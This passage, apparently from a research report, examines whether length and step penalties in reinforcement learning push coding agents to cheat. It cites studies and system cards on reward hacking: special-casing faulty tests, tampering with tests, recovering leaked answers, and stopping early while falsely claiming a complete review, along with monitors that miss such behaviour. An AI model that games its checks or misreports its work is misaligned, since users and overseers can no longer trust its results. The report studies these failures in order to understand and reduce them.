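That can't be the whole explanation, because *hacktrace* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with ordinary GRPO and found cheating in 95.9% of the answers that passed, compared with 4.0% under a strong penalty from a monitor. The number of exploits seems a more likely reason for EleutherAI's result. In *Steering RL Training*, one trick worked on every problem, so each success made the next more likely. EleutherAI's models had to find different tricks for different problems, and some were hard to find even for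 the best open models. A length penalty would make little difference to exploits that a model almost never finds.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

It is often hard to prove that a finished model has cheated, since a program that passes the tests may be a legitimate solution. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, avoids this problem by changing a task's tests so that they contradict the task's description or each other. A program that follows the description must then fail, so any pass counts as cheating.

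*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on this benchmark. Half of the impossible tasks had a test with the wrong expected value, and the rest had two tests that required incompatible results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (1.7%). All the cheating was on tasks with a wrong expected value, where Sonnet's rate was 43%.

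These models wrote programs that treated the faulty test as a special case, and none of them edited the tests, although they had permission to. In an earlier trial with Qwen3.5-4B, the agent edited a contradictory test in 9 of 12 runs and reported the edits. After Ghosh banned editing the tests and instructed the agent to report if they could not all pass, it reported the failure in all 12 runs.

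Instructions also had a large effect on how often Sonnet cheated. On one set of 60 impossible tasks, it cheated 22 times with the ordinary prompt, 6 times when the prompt added that someone would review the work, and once when the prompt told it not to special-case tests. It passed the ordinary versions as often as before. When asked for a final report, the models admitted every special case, but Sonnet and Opus never volunteered one while working. Some of this cheating may have come from uncertainty about whether the test or the description took priority. That would not excuse the silence, because a user would still need to know about the conflict.

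Sonnet and the other models usually cheated early. The median cheat came at the fourth turn, out of a maximum of 30, and 16 of the 55 cheats came before the agent had run any tests. Agents that cheated had not failed more times in a row than those that didn't. The cheating agents seem to have read the tests, noticed the contradiction and written a special case for it.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) also found that agents cheat more when tests are faulty. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems. Nine were ambiguous, meaning the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the description. The table shows how often each agent wrote expected answers into its program or read them from the test file.

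| Agent and model | 145 clear problems | 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 22.2% |

The models are old and the right-hand column covers only four, three and two problems, but the contrast is large. On the clear problems, Claude Code was much more likely to write a program that handled many of the test cases without solving the general problem, which it did 20.7% of the time. Gabor and colleagues call such programs misaligned but don't count them as reward hacking, though many of the programs would qualify as corner-cutting.

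Impossible tasks show how willing a model is to cheat when it can't pass honestly, but a length penalty is most worrying on tasks the model can already do. On the ordinary versions of the tasks, Ghosh's judge flagged only 5 of 202 passes. Three came from a task with a faulty test, and most of the others were attempts to install a software package. A developer could still use impossible tasks to compare two versions of one model, trained with and without a length penalty, but should test both on solvable tasks too.

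### Cheating rates in current models

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, the tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover much more than rigged tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was using.

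| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences near the top of the table mean little.

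Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast, cheap model, has the highest cheating rate, but training for efficiency may not be the reason. A model can be fast because it is small, without any training to write less. Flash also belongs to an older generation than the Gemini 4 models, and rates can change a lot between generations. Opus 5.5, for example, cheated much less often than Opus 5. Google may have trained the models on different tasks, with stronger or weaker verifiers, or made more effort to prevent cheating in the newer ones.

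Capability is another possible explanation. In the SpecBench experiments described earlier, Zhao and colleagues found that less capable models had larger gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. A small model might therefore cheat more just because it can solve fewer problems without cheating.

Other cheap models don't follow the pattern. OpenAI's cheaper Sol cheated about as rarely as the flagship Astra. Among the three Anthropic models in Ghosh's tests, Haiku, the smallest, had the lowest rate, and Sonnet, the middle model, had by far the highest. These figures don't rule out an effect from efficiency training, since the developers may have trained all of these models to be brief. Comparing finished products can't show whether such training increases cheating, because the products differ in too many other ways.

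### Other reasons to rig a test

Weak or faulty tests are the most basic cause, because an exploit can earn reward only if the verifier accepts it. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used an AI judge to find training tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. Tasks that the model never solved were much more likely to have these faults. So when a model cheats on the tasks that seem hardest, those tasks may be impossible to pass honestly.

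Across three sets of software problems, filtering out such tasks and monitoring the agent's behaviour together cut the share that the model solved by hacking from 28.57% to 0.56% and raised the share it solved legitimately from 40.22% to 60.53%. Neither measure changes the reward for a long attempt.

The Qwen Team also recorded which suspicious behaviours went with success during training:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
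|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieving a finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Attempts in which agents tampered with the tests passed less often than average, while attempts in which they found a finished solution passed more often. The team had already made these environments harder to exploit, which could explain the lower pass rate for tampering. Agents might also tamper more on difficult tasks. Even so, the table suggests that agents gained more from leaked answers than from tampering with the tests.

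Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every model tried to recover leaked answers even in an environment secured against leaks, mostly on the hardest problems. The models searched the project's history, then its underlying storage, then the whole file system. Gui argues that they learned this shortcut from training environments that did leak answers, but this is an inference, because the secured environment shows only that they have the habit. As with the hidden Wordle solutions described earlier, a step penalty would discourage a long search for the answer but favour a quick one.

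Zhao and colleagues found that the largest gaps between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. They attribute this mainly to the growing number of ways a program's parts have to work together. Some of these gaps come from a lack of skill, but large projects also give an agent more opportunities to cheat.

A model may also learn to pay attention to the grader itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The "grader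 gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use a given style. If the copy whose grader preferred that style used it in 70% of its programs and the other copy used it in 30%, the gap would be 40 points.

This gap tended to grow during training, while similar comparisons that left out the grader stayed close to zero. The later model's honesty also depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had promised not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. How willing the later model was to break that promise depended heavily on whether the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means.

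Reward hacking and attention to the grader can occur separately. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model could skip difficult tests out of habit, without thinking about the grader. We also can't tell from the trend which part of training caused it. If OpenAI had rewarded brevity during that run, the later versions would have had more exposure to that reward, but also to every other part of the training.

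### Switching a length penalty on and off

A search in early December 2026 found no published experiment that compared training with and without a length or step penalty when the model had a known exploit that earned reward. Several experiments meet some of these conditions. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, by two MATS researchers, compares models trained with and without a penalty, but on maths problems with no exploit. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) removes a length penalty from a coding agent's training while keeping the same tools and test-based reward. That is the right kind of comparison, but the paper is about a training optimizer, and its penalty applies to long responses within a turn rather than to the whole attempt.

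Normann and colleagues come closest in one respect, because they found that an efficiency bonus made a kind of shortcut worse. They trained security agents with and without a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds. After 1,000 training steps, the agents succeeded on 75% of new tasks with the bonus and 83% without it. When the reward also favoured low cost, they succeeded on 79% with the bonus and 87% without it. Success on the training tasks stayed high throughout, so the agents had apparently learned habits that worked only on those tasks. They broke no rule and didn't fool the verifier. Each figure comes from 100 test runs, so either gap could be chance, though chance is less likely to explain both because they point the same way.

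The coding environment from *Steering RL Training* would suit the missing experiment. Its code is public, and even the runs that needed an extra GPU cost about $60 each. Three runs with a length penalty and three without would cost less than $400.

The problems would have to change, though. On the original ones, hacking reaches 79% without a penalty, which leaves little room for a penalty to increase it. The researchers also removed every problem that the model solved in all 16 attempts. Those easy problems would be the most useful here, because an exploit earns no extra reward on them unless the reward favours short answers.

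The result is hard to predict. Adding a fake test function to a working solution makes it longer, so a length penalty would at first discourage the model from adding one. The penalty would favour the exploit only if the model also left out most of the solution. In some of the original runs, the model did move in that direction late in training, when fewer of its responses combined a correct answer with replaced tests and more were outright hacks. A length penalty might therefore delay the discovery of this exploit but, once the model had found it, lead the model to stop solving the problem sooner.

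## Agents charged for every step and tool call

Companies already train commercial agents with a penalty for every step, though nobody has published an experiment that shows whether this encourages cheating. The best-documented case is Composer 2, a coding agent from the AI code editor company Cursor. Cursor took an open model, Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning in close imitations of real Cursor sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) describes a reward for correct, succinct and well-engineered code, minus a penalty for the length of the run.

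The penalty depends on a single quantity, *x*, which is a weighted sum of the tokens the model spends on thinking, the tokens in its tool calls, the tokens the tools return, the tokens in its final message, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The formula is

*C*(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*)),

where *k* and *q* control how quickly the curve flattens. Cursor hasn't published their values, the weights in *x*, or how large the penalty is compared with the reward for correct code.

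With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5 (example values, not Cursor's), the penalty is 2(√(1 + *x*) − 1). Raising *x* from 3 to 8 adds 2.0 to the penalty, while raising it from 99 to 104 adds only about 0.5. Cursor chose this shape because users notice extra effort more on a task that needs a few tool calls than on one that needs hundreds.

### What a flattening penalty protects

For an agent that has already used 99 units, one more adds about 0.10 to the penalty, so skipping a last check reduces the penalty very little. The increase is 0.47 for an agent that has used 3 units. If the extra unit is one more test run, the penalty discourages it nearly five times as strongly on the short task.

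A test run also adds to *x*, because Cursor counts the call, any extra turn and the output. The agent can honestly reduce this by printing only the failures, but avoiding it entirely means skipping the tests, which would usually be corner-cutting.

Compared with a straight-line penalty that also deducts 18 points for 99 units, the curve gives exploits a bigger advantage on short tasks and a slightly smaller one on long tasks. On a task that takes 8 units of honest work, a 3-unit exploit saves 2.0 points under the curve and 0.9 under the straight line. On a 99-unit task, the same exploit saves 16 points under the curve and 17.5 under the straight line. Short tasks are often easy ones, and in the earlier arithmetic, length penalties looked most worrying on easy tasks.

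The curve discourages cheating late in a long run more than the straight line does. Suppose an agent has done 99 units of honest work and could either finish properly in 5 more or cheat in 1. Cheating saves about 0.4 points under the curve and 0.7 under the straight line. This difference matters because many agents start exploiting only partway through a run, as in *BenchShield*.

Cursor says it adds the penalty to the reward and mentions no exception for failed attempts. If the penalty does apply to every attempt, it has the same drawbacks on hard tasks as the penalties in the earlier arithmetic.

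The penalty doesn't seem to have made Composer 2 unusually terse. On Cursor's own benchmark, its runs used about as many tokens as those of other models. Cursor published no comparison with a version trained without the penalty, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Parallel calls, long comments and the terminal

Cursor credits length penalties with teaching the model some efficient habits, such as making several tool calls in parallel. Developers want this kind of saving because it reduces turns without skipping work.

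The model also sometimes began to leave long chains of thought in code comments, or to use only the terminal. Cursor gives these as examples of behaviour it watches for and sometimes corrects with additional rewards, but it doesn't say that the length penalty caused either one.

The penalty could explain the comments if Cursor penalised tool-call tokens less than thinking tokens. The model writes comments through a tool call, so moving its reasoning there would then reduce the penalty. For example, if a thinking token counted as 1 and a tool-call token as 0.5, moving 1,000 tokens of reasoning into comments would lower *x* by 500. With equal weights, *x* would stay the same. Moving the reasoning to lower *x* would be gaming the penalty, much as other models did when they learned to reason in Chinese after researchers penalised them by the word. The model might also have written long comments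 because another reward favoured well-explained code, or because reasoning next to the code helped it get the code right.

The terminal has a similar appeal, because one command can search a project, edit several files and run the tests. But the model may simply have been more reliable with the terminal. Cursor also penalised some poor tool calls, which could have made the more specialised tools riskier to use.

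Cursor could separate these causes by repeating the training from the same starting point without the length penalty. If the comments still grew, the penalty would not be needed to explain the growth. Cursor could also change one of the penalty's weights at a time. If the penalty drives the behaviour, weighting thinking and tool-call tokens equally should shorten the comments, and raising the penalty per call should make the model use the terminal more.

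Neither habit is an exploit in the sense used here, because neither makes bad code pass the tests.

### When every attempt passes

Like GRPO, Cursor's training algorithm compares several attempts at the same task, but it doesn't divide their scores by the group's standard deviation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that dividing causes small differences in behaviour to be "massively upweighted" when every attempt is equally correct. This is why, as described earlier, even a tiny penalty can strongly favour short exploits. Without the division, short exploits still have an advantage, but the developer can keep it small.

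Groups in which every attempt passes become more common as a model improves. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the next version began getting most problems right during training, so Cursor selected and created harder tasks as training went on. The harder tasks should also reduce the number of groups in which length decides which attempts training favours, though Cursor's aim was to keep making the model more capable.

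### How Composer cheated, and how Cursor noticed

Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and the new tasks gave it new ways to cheat. In some, an agent first deleted a feature from a working codebase, and the model had to rebuild the feature so that its tests passed. In one case, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out the file's format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface.

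Cursor found these cases with what it calls agentic monitoring tools. Tests alone might well have missed them, because recovered code can be correct, like the answers o3 copied from the grader's file.

Cursor attributes this reward hacking to creating synthetic tasks at scale, and its post doesn't mention a length penalty. Decoding an unfamiliar cache file also sounds like it would take many steps, so a penalty for each step might have discouraged it at first. Cursor gives no figures for how long these runs were compared with runs without reward hacking.

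Some evidence suggests that the earlier model, Composer 2, behaved similarly. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says the model sometimes detects that it is in a fake environment and tries tricks to get a better reward. Composer 2 was trained with a length penalty, but an anecdote about one model can't show what the penalty contributed.

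In a separate account of training Composer on its responses to users, Cursor traces two other tricks to faults in its training methods. One arose because Cursor threw out any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls when Composer was likely to fail, because those failures were then never penalized. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples and treating them as bad outcomes. Wu and colleagues had a similar problem when they excluded overlong maths answers from training.

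Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. This is harder to classify than the broken calls, since a clarifying question can be what the user needs. It is a shortcut when the model asks only to avoid having its edits scored. A length penalty could strengthen either habit if that habit shortened the attempt, but both developed for reasons unrelated to length.

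Penalising a whole run is an imprecise way to correct one bad step. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a method that targets individual messages. For example, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training system inserts a reminder listing the available tools and records how this changes the model's probabilities for its next words. It then trains the model, for that turn only, to match those probabilities without the reminder. This could discourage a wasteful call without penalising useful test runs. Cursor reports using the method for coding style and communication, among other things, but doesn't say whether it used it against cheating.

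### DeepSeek's effort levels

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has also published both a length penalty and a list of misbehaviour. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training a model to follow an effort setting from 1 to 100, stated in the prompt. Each attempt loses points in proportion to its reasoning tokens, up to a maximum deduction, and the deduction per token falls exponentially as the effort setting rises. DeepSeek used this penalty on agent tasks as well as single answers. Unlike Cursor's penalty, it counts only reasoning, so an extra tool call doesn't add to the deduction unless the model reasons about it.

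During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek frequently saw agents attempt reward hacking or crash their environments by accident. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws, and some obtained answers through servers that supply software packages. Others deleted critical programs or the whole file system. DeepSeek tightened restrictions on files and networks and began treating a crash as a failed attempt. Some agents still looked for exploits in the final tests, with internet access restricted and project histories removed.

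DeepSeek doesn't link any of this to the length penalty. But its model is unusually convenient for testing whether there is a link, because DeepSeek trained the same weights under both heavy and light penalties. A researcher could give the model tasks with a known exploit and compare how often it cheats at low and high effort. A difference would suggest a link, though the wording of the effort instruction could affect behaviour by itself, and a habit learned at one effort level could spread to the others.

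The published results by effort level cover accuracy and output length. Raising effort from 25 to 100 increased the share of tasks solved on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, from 66.0% to 74.2%. Across the benchmarks, the higher setting used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens. According to DeepSeek, the setting controls how much the agent explores and verifies over the whole run, so at low effort the agent saves tokens partly by checking less.

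DeepSeek also created efficiency pressure unintentionally. To keep its computers busy, it started new attempts without waiting for slow ones to finish. Short attempts finished first and dominated the early training batches, so DeepSeek sometimes discarded them to stop the model from learning to be too brief. Quick exploits would presumably be overrepresented in those batches too. A developer could therefore favour short runs even without a length term in the reward.

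### Training agents to work within a budget

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford made a much more controlled comparison in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026). They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. In AppWorld, the agents wrote Python code to complete everyday tasks in simulated apps, with a limit on tokens, steps or calls to the apps. In BabyAI, they moved around a small grid with a limit on turns. The prompt gave the total budget, and each later message gave the amount left.

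The team compared ten rewards that took the budget into account with one that depended only on completing the task. The table includes five of the ten. The last column shows how far each reward fell below the best one at the same budget, averaged over eight combinations of model, environment and type of budget.

| Reward | How it treats a run | Average gap in success within budget |
|---|---|---|
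| Dual | Overspending costs an adjustable amount, plus more for larger overruns | 2.92 points |
| Gate | Success within budget earns 1 and anything else earns 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | Every run loses points from its first action | 3.75 |
| Gate-Neg | As Gate, but any run over budget gets −1 | 6.00 |
| Trunc | The run stops at the budget | 7.56 |

Before this training, the 9B model completed only 37% of AppWorld tasks within 36 steps, and the 4B model completed 19%. Training on task success alone helped, but the better budget rewards helped more. The exact ranking is less certain because most comparisons used a single training run, and repeat runs with one of the other rewards differed by about ten percentage points at some budgets.

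Part of the improvement came from legitimately combining app calls, which the prompt had told all the models to do where possible. With a budget of 10 steps, the 9B models trained with three of the budget rewards made around 1.9 app calls per step, while the model trained only on task success made about one.

Gate-Neg, which Lamb and colleagues adapted from the training of the Kimi K3 model, shows how a budget can discourage honest effort. Suppose an agent's next step will either finish the task within the budget or exceed it, and stopping gives a reward of 0. Under Gate, trying can't lower the reward below 0. Under Gate-Neg, success gives 1 and exceeding the budget gives −1, so trying has a higher expected reward than stopping only if the chance of success is above 50%. An available quick exploit becomes more attractive relative to an honest try because it avoids the risk of a negative reward.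 Gate-Neg generally kept agents within budget most reliably, and the researchers suspect that it made them hesitant near the limit.

The study didn't measure rule-breaking. Lamb and colleagues use "compliance" to mean only that the agent finished within its budget. But the AppWorld prompt did contain rules that took extra steps to follow. The rules required agents to look up an app function's specification before calling it, write small chunks of code, and make sure everything worked before making an irreversible change.

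One example from training shows how a budget could conflict with those rules. With two of its 15 steps left, an agent wrote, "I can batch multiple delete calls in one step," and combined the deletions in a single block of code. This may have been safe if the agent had already checked what it was deleting, but otherwise it would have seen any mistake only after all the deletions had run.

The agents trained with budget rewards and those trained with a reward for task success alone had the same tasks, prompts and training method. The comparison still lacks a known exploit and a strict check for cheating. A simpler first step would be to count how often each agent called a function without looking up its specification. If agents trained with budget rewards did this more often, especially under tight budgets, that would be direct evidence that penalizing steps teaches agents to break rules.

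## Agents that stop early and report success

The simplest way for an agent to save steps is to stop before the work is finished. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes large coding agents doing this during training. The agent guessed in its chain of thought which tests the evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy tests of its own, and declared the task done as soon as they passed. It left edge cases uncovered and never met the real requirement. Agents doing other kinds of work also handed over barely acceptable results after very few steps, when they could have done much better.

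Fu first took this for reward hacking, then decided it was something else. The agents guessed what the grader required and did just enough to meet it. They didn't rewrite the tests that judged them, hardcode expected values, make the program exit early or tamper with the reward. This report calls their behavior corner-cutting, because the easy tests were their own and they left the real verifier alone. An easy test would have been an exploit if the agents' own tests had decided the reward.

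Monitors for cheating miss agents that stop early and report success because they look for forbidden actions, and here each step is legitimate. For example, one of Anthropic's classifiers looks for attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside a task's own materials. It flagged successful cheating by Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 0.06% of training episodes on a large family of coding tasks. An agent that writes an easy test and stops does none of those things, so it wouldn't raise that figure however often it did this.

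Fu found that forcing the agent to keep going, or giving it better examples to imitate, helped a lot. Fu also thinks the problem gets worse as models become more capable. Fu gives no rates, so the account is useful mainly as a practitioner's description of the pattern.

### Anthropic's measurements of "laziness"

The October 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 describes a broader problem, agentic "laziness", in which "models stop working on a problem prematurely, give incomplete answers, or cut corners". To reduce it, Anthropic trained the model with precise information about how much of its context window (the text it can hold at once, up to 200,000 tokens) it had used. The model learned to wrap up near the limit and to keep working when it was far away. Anthropic found this effective alongside other measures, but published no figures for it.

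The May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives figures from separate tests of skipped checking and misleading reports. To test checking, Anthropic wrote small, deliberately confusing programs. In one, a function silently capped a number it received from another function, and the model had to work out what value the program would use. A model that guessed from the names instead of tracing the code through several files got it wrong. Opus 4.7 did this 25% of the time and Opus 4.8 never did.

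Anthropic tested reporting by giving models a record of coding work containing failures that a user would probably miss, then asking for a summary. Opus 4.8 left out the important failures 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic calls these "toy" evaluations and warns that laziness is most likely in much longer sessions.

*The More Honest AI Gets, the More Hidden Its Laziness* (2026), a commentary on that card, cites evidence from longer sessions. Pilot users complained of "excessive hesitation and early stopping". One user asked Opus 4.8 to watch a set of automated checks until they passed. Over three days the model repeatedly reported that it was watching them, although the monitoring process had stopped. It admitted this when the user asked directly.

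Newer models may falsely report success less often. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim it had completed a task when it hadn't.

### Files that agents never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured skipped work and false reports in the same runs. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks, such as auditing the 100 files of a billing service for security risks or vetting 240 files of mathematical proofs. Twelve models each received every task 20 times. One model refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The agents were free to read every file and were asked in the prompts to report how they had scoped the review.

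The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file. By this lenient standard, agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose that it had left files unopened. The researchers also planted defects in the files and checked how many the final reports missed.

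| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened without disclosing it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 13.3% | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. The misses came mainly from unread files. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the evidence and 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted they hadn't opened every file missed even more, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where defects were hard to spot, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

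Sonnet 5, the weakest of the three Claude models, opened every file in 25% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 5 and 47% for Fable 5. These results don't support Fu's impression that more capable models do worse. But when a run was incomplete, more capable models were no more likely to admit it. Even Opus 5, which had the lowest rate of misleading reports, misled the user in 59% of its incomplete runs, far above the 3.7% rate for Opus 4.8, an earlier model, on Anthropic's summary test. The tests are very different, but the contrast fits Anthropic's warning about short tests.

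The rates don't carry over to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks large and scattered the evidence across many files, because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also adjusted the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus.

### How often it happens in real use

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the AI research organisation Transluce, used an AI judge to search 8,600 real coding sessions for "overselling", which includes declaring unfinished tasks done and concealing errors. The judge marked a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a live product.

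The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, but in only 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. In one case, an agent was updating a set of tests and deleted one that it had failed to convert. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, then told the user that the tests had been converted.

A looser standard gives a much higher figure. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 work reports from SWE-chat and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Some of these claims probably come from carelessness or overconfidence. In one session, an agent added code to set up a database and reported, without checking, that the necessary tables would now exist. The code discarded every command because each one began with a comment.

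### Skipped work and false reports

The agent that repaired the sign handling but never opened the two neighbouring functions has cut a corner, even if its final message mentions only the repair. If the message also claims that the other functions are fine, the agent has broken a rule too. People who delegate work rely on a true account of it, so the rule against false reports applies even if the prompt doesn't state it.

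An agent that doesn't mention the work it skipped may or may not be breaking a rule. In OverclaimBench, the agent was asked how it had scoped its review, so leaving out the files it hadn't opened went against an instruction. Without that request, the omission would be harder to classify, though a confident verdict on a whole project still implies that the agent looked at all of it.

The rule applies whether or not the agent intended to deceive. An agent that reports reading a file it never opened has made a false statement, which its record of tool calls contradicts. The agent may have lost track rather than lied, and this could be what happened when Opus 4.8 kept reporting that it was watching the checks. The difference matters for judging the model's honesty, but the user is misled either way.

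Whether a false report is also an exploit depends on the verifier. If the reward comes from hidden tests, a false claim in the final message doesn't affect it, but an AI judge that reads only that message could pass a failed task because of the claim.

A length penalty would encourage skipping the checks much more than lying about them. Checking two functions takes several steps, so skipping those checks makes the run noticeably shorter. But "I didn't check the other functions" is about as long as "I checked the other functions", so the penalty gives the false version almost no advantage.

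The penalty could still make false reports more common by making the agent skip work more often. Suppose an agent skips work in 20% of runs and hides it in 80% of those, so 16% of all runs mislead the user. If a penalty raised the rate of skipping to 40% and the agent still hid it 80% of the time, 32% of all runs would mislead the user.

A further experiment by Smyth and colleagues shows the same effect in reverse. They required six models to hand parts of the review to subagents (copies that work on a piece of the task), and compared this with runs in which they banned subagents. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Because far fewer reviews were incomplete, the share of all runs that misled the user still fell, from 46% to 30.5%.

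### Four possible explanations

Agents might stop early and report success for at least four reasons, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Possible cause | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| A length penalty | The same model trained without the penalty skips less work, especially work that takes many steps |
| A shallow verifier | Agents skip what the verifier can't see, and training with a verifier that checks the whole run reduces both skipping and false claims |
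| Limited context | Agents stop mainly on tasks that nearly fill the context window, or when they can't tell how much room is left |
| Imitation of human summaries | Agents write confident reports even before reinforcement learning, however little they have read |

Some evidence suggests that efficiency pressure can cause agents to skip work. The penalised Qwen3-4B model left methods out of a class, though its answers then failed the benchmark. Smyth and colleagues also cite Shen and colleagues (2025), who found that agents trained on short interactions stopped early even when they could have continued. A penalty that applies to failed attempts could add to this by making agents better off quitting a hard task than trying it. A low effort setting can't explain the OverclaimBench results, because the agents ran at high reasoning effort.

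A length penalty generally rewards skipping work only if the verifier doesn't detect the omission. If a model could do the whole job, a shallow verifier without a length penalty gives it no extra reward for skipping the unchecked part, but adding the penalty does. A verifier that relies on the agent's final message may be enough by itself to encourage false reports, because an agent that can't finish a task can still pass by claiming success.

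Fu's description of agents guessing at tests fits the shallow-verifier explanation, and so does the attention to graders that o3 appeared to learn during training. Anthropic saw similar reasoning in Mythos 5.1, which mentioned a grader in most of its long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, even though the prompts didn't mention one. The rate hardly rose during that training, so the habit seems to have come from somewhere else. Anthropic doesn't think most of these episodes involved gaming the grader.

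OpenAI has blamed this kind of grading for false claims that o3 made about its own actions. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for honestly admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Either that training didn't carry over to long reviews, or the grading wasn't the only cause.

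Smyth and colleagues also suggest a version of this explanation in which the verifier has no flaw. If the training tasks were short enough that the model always finished them, it would always have both done the work and claimed to have done it. Training would then never have taught the model which of the two mattered, and it would make false claims of success only on longer tasks that it didn't finish.

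Limited context is a poor explanation for why agents stopped early in OverclaimBench. The files for the largest task would fill 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models, and the files for any other task would fill at most 27%. The agents could still have learned to stop early in training. Anthropic noted that training episodes were hitting the context limit more often as models improved, and a limit that ends an attempt works like a hard token budget. If that taught agents to stop early, efficiency pressure would be partly responsible, even though no developer meant to shorten the runs.

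Imitation of human summaries would explain why the agents' reports depended so little on the work they had done. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Some agents that approved a faulty proof restated the wrong step in its correct form and then wrote that every step was justified, as if they were describing the proof they expected to find. Human developers presumably write most of their summaries after finishing the work, so a model that copies the style could also copy the claim of completion.

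Imitation doesn't easily explain the differences between models, though. In every incomplete run, Opus 5 either disclosed the gap or claimed a complete review. Grok 4.6 did neither in 54 of its 100 runs and claimed a complete review in only 8. The companies' own training probably shaped how these models report their work.

None of these sources discloses the rewards used to train the agents, so none shows that efficiency training causes early stopping or false reports. A developer could test this by training the same agent with and without a length penalty, then counting skipped files and false claims separately. If the penalty causes early stopping, the agent trained with it should skip more files. The share of skipped files that it hides should stay about the same unless the verifier also rewards claims of success.

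## Agents told that time or money is short

A researcher can test how a trained model reacts to scarcity by writing in the prompt that a deadline is close or that the budget is nearly gone. Because the test involves no training, it doesn't show how training under those limits affects the model's behavior.

An agent's reaction to a stated deadline may not show whether efficiency training taught it to take shortcuts. One model might cut corners near a deadline because people do so in the text it was trained on, even though its developer never rewarded brevity. Another might skip its checks in every run, with or without a deadline, because a length penalty rewarded the habit. A test that compares runs with and without a stated deadline would detect the first model's shortcuts but miss the second's, although only the second model learned its habit from efficiency pressure.

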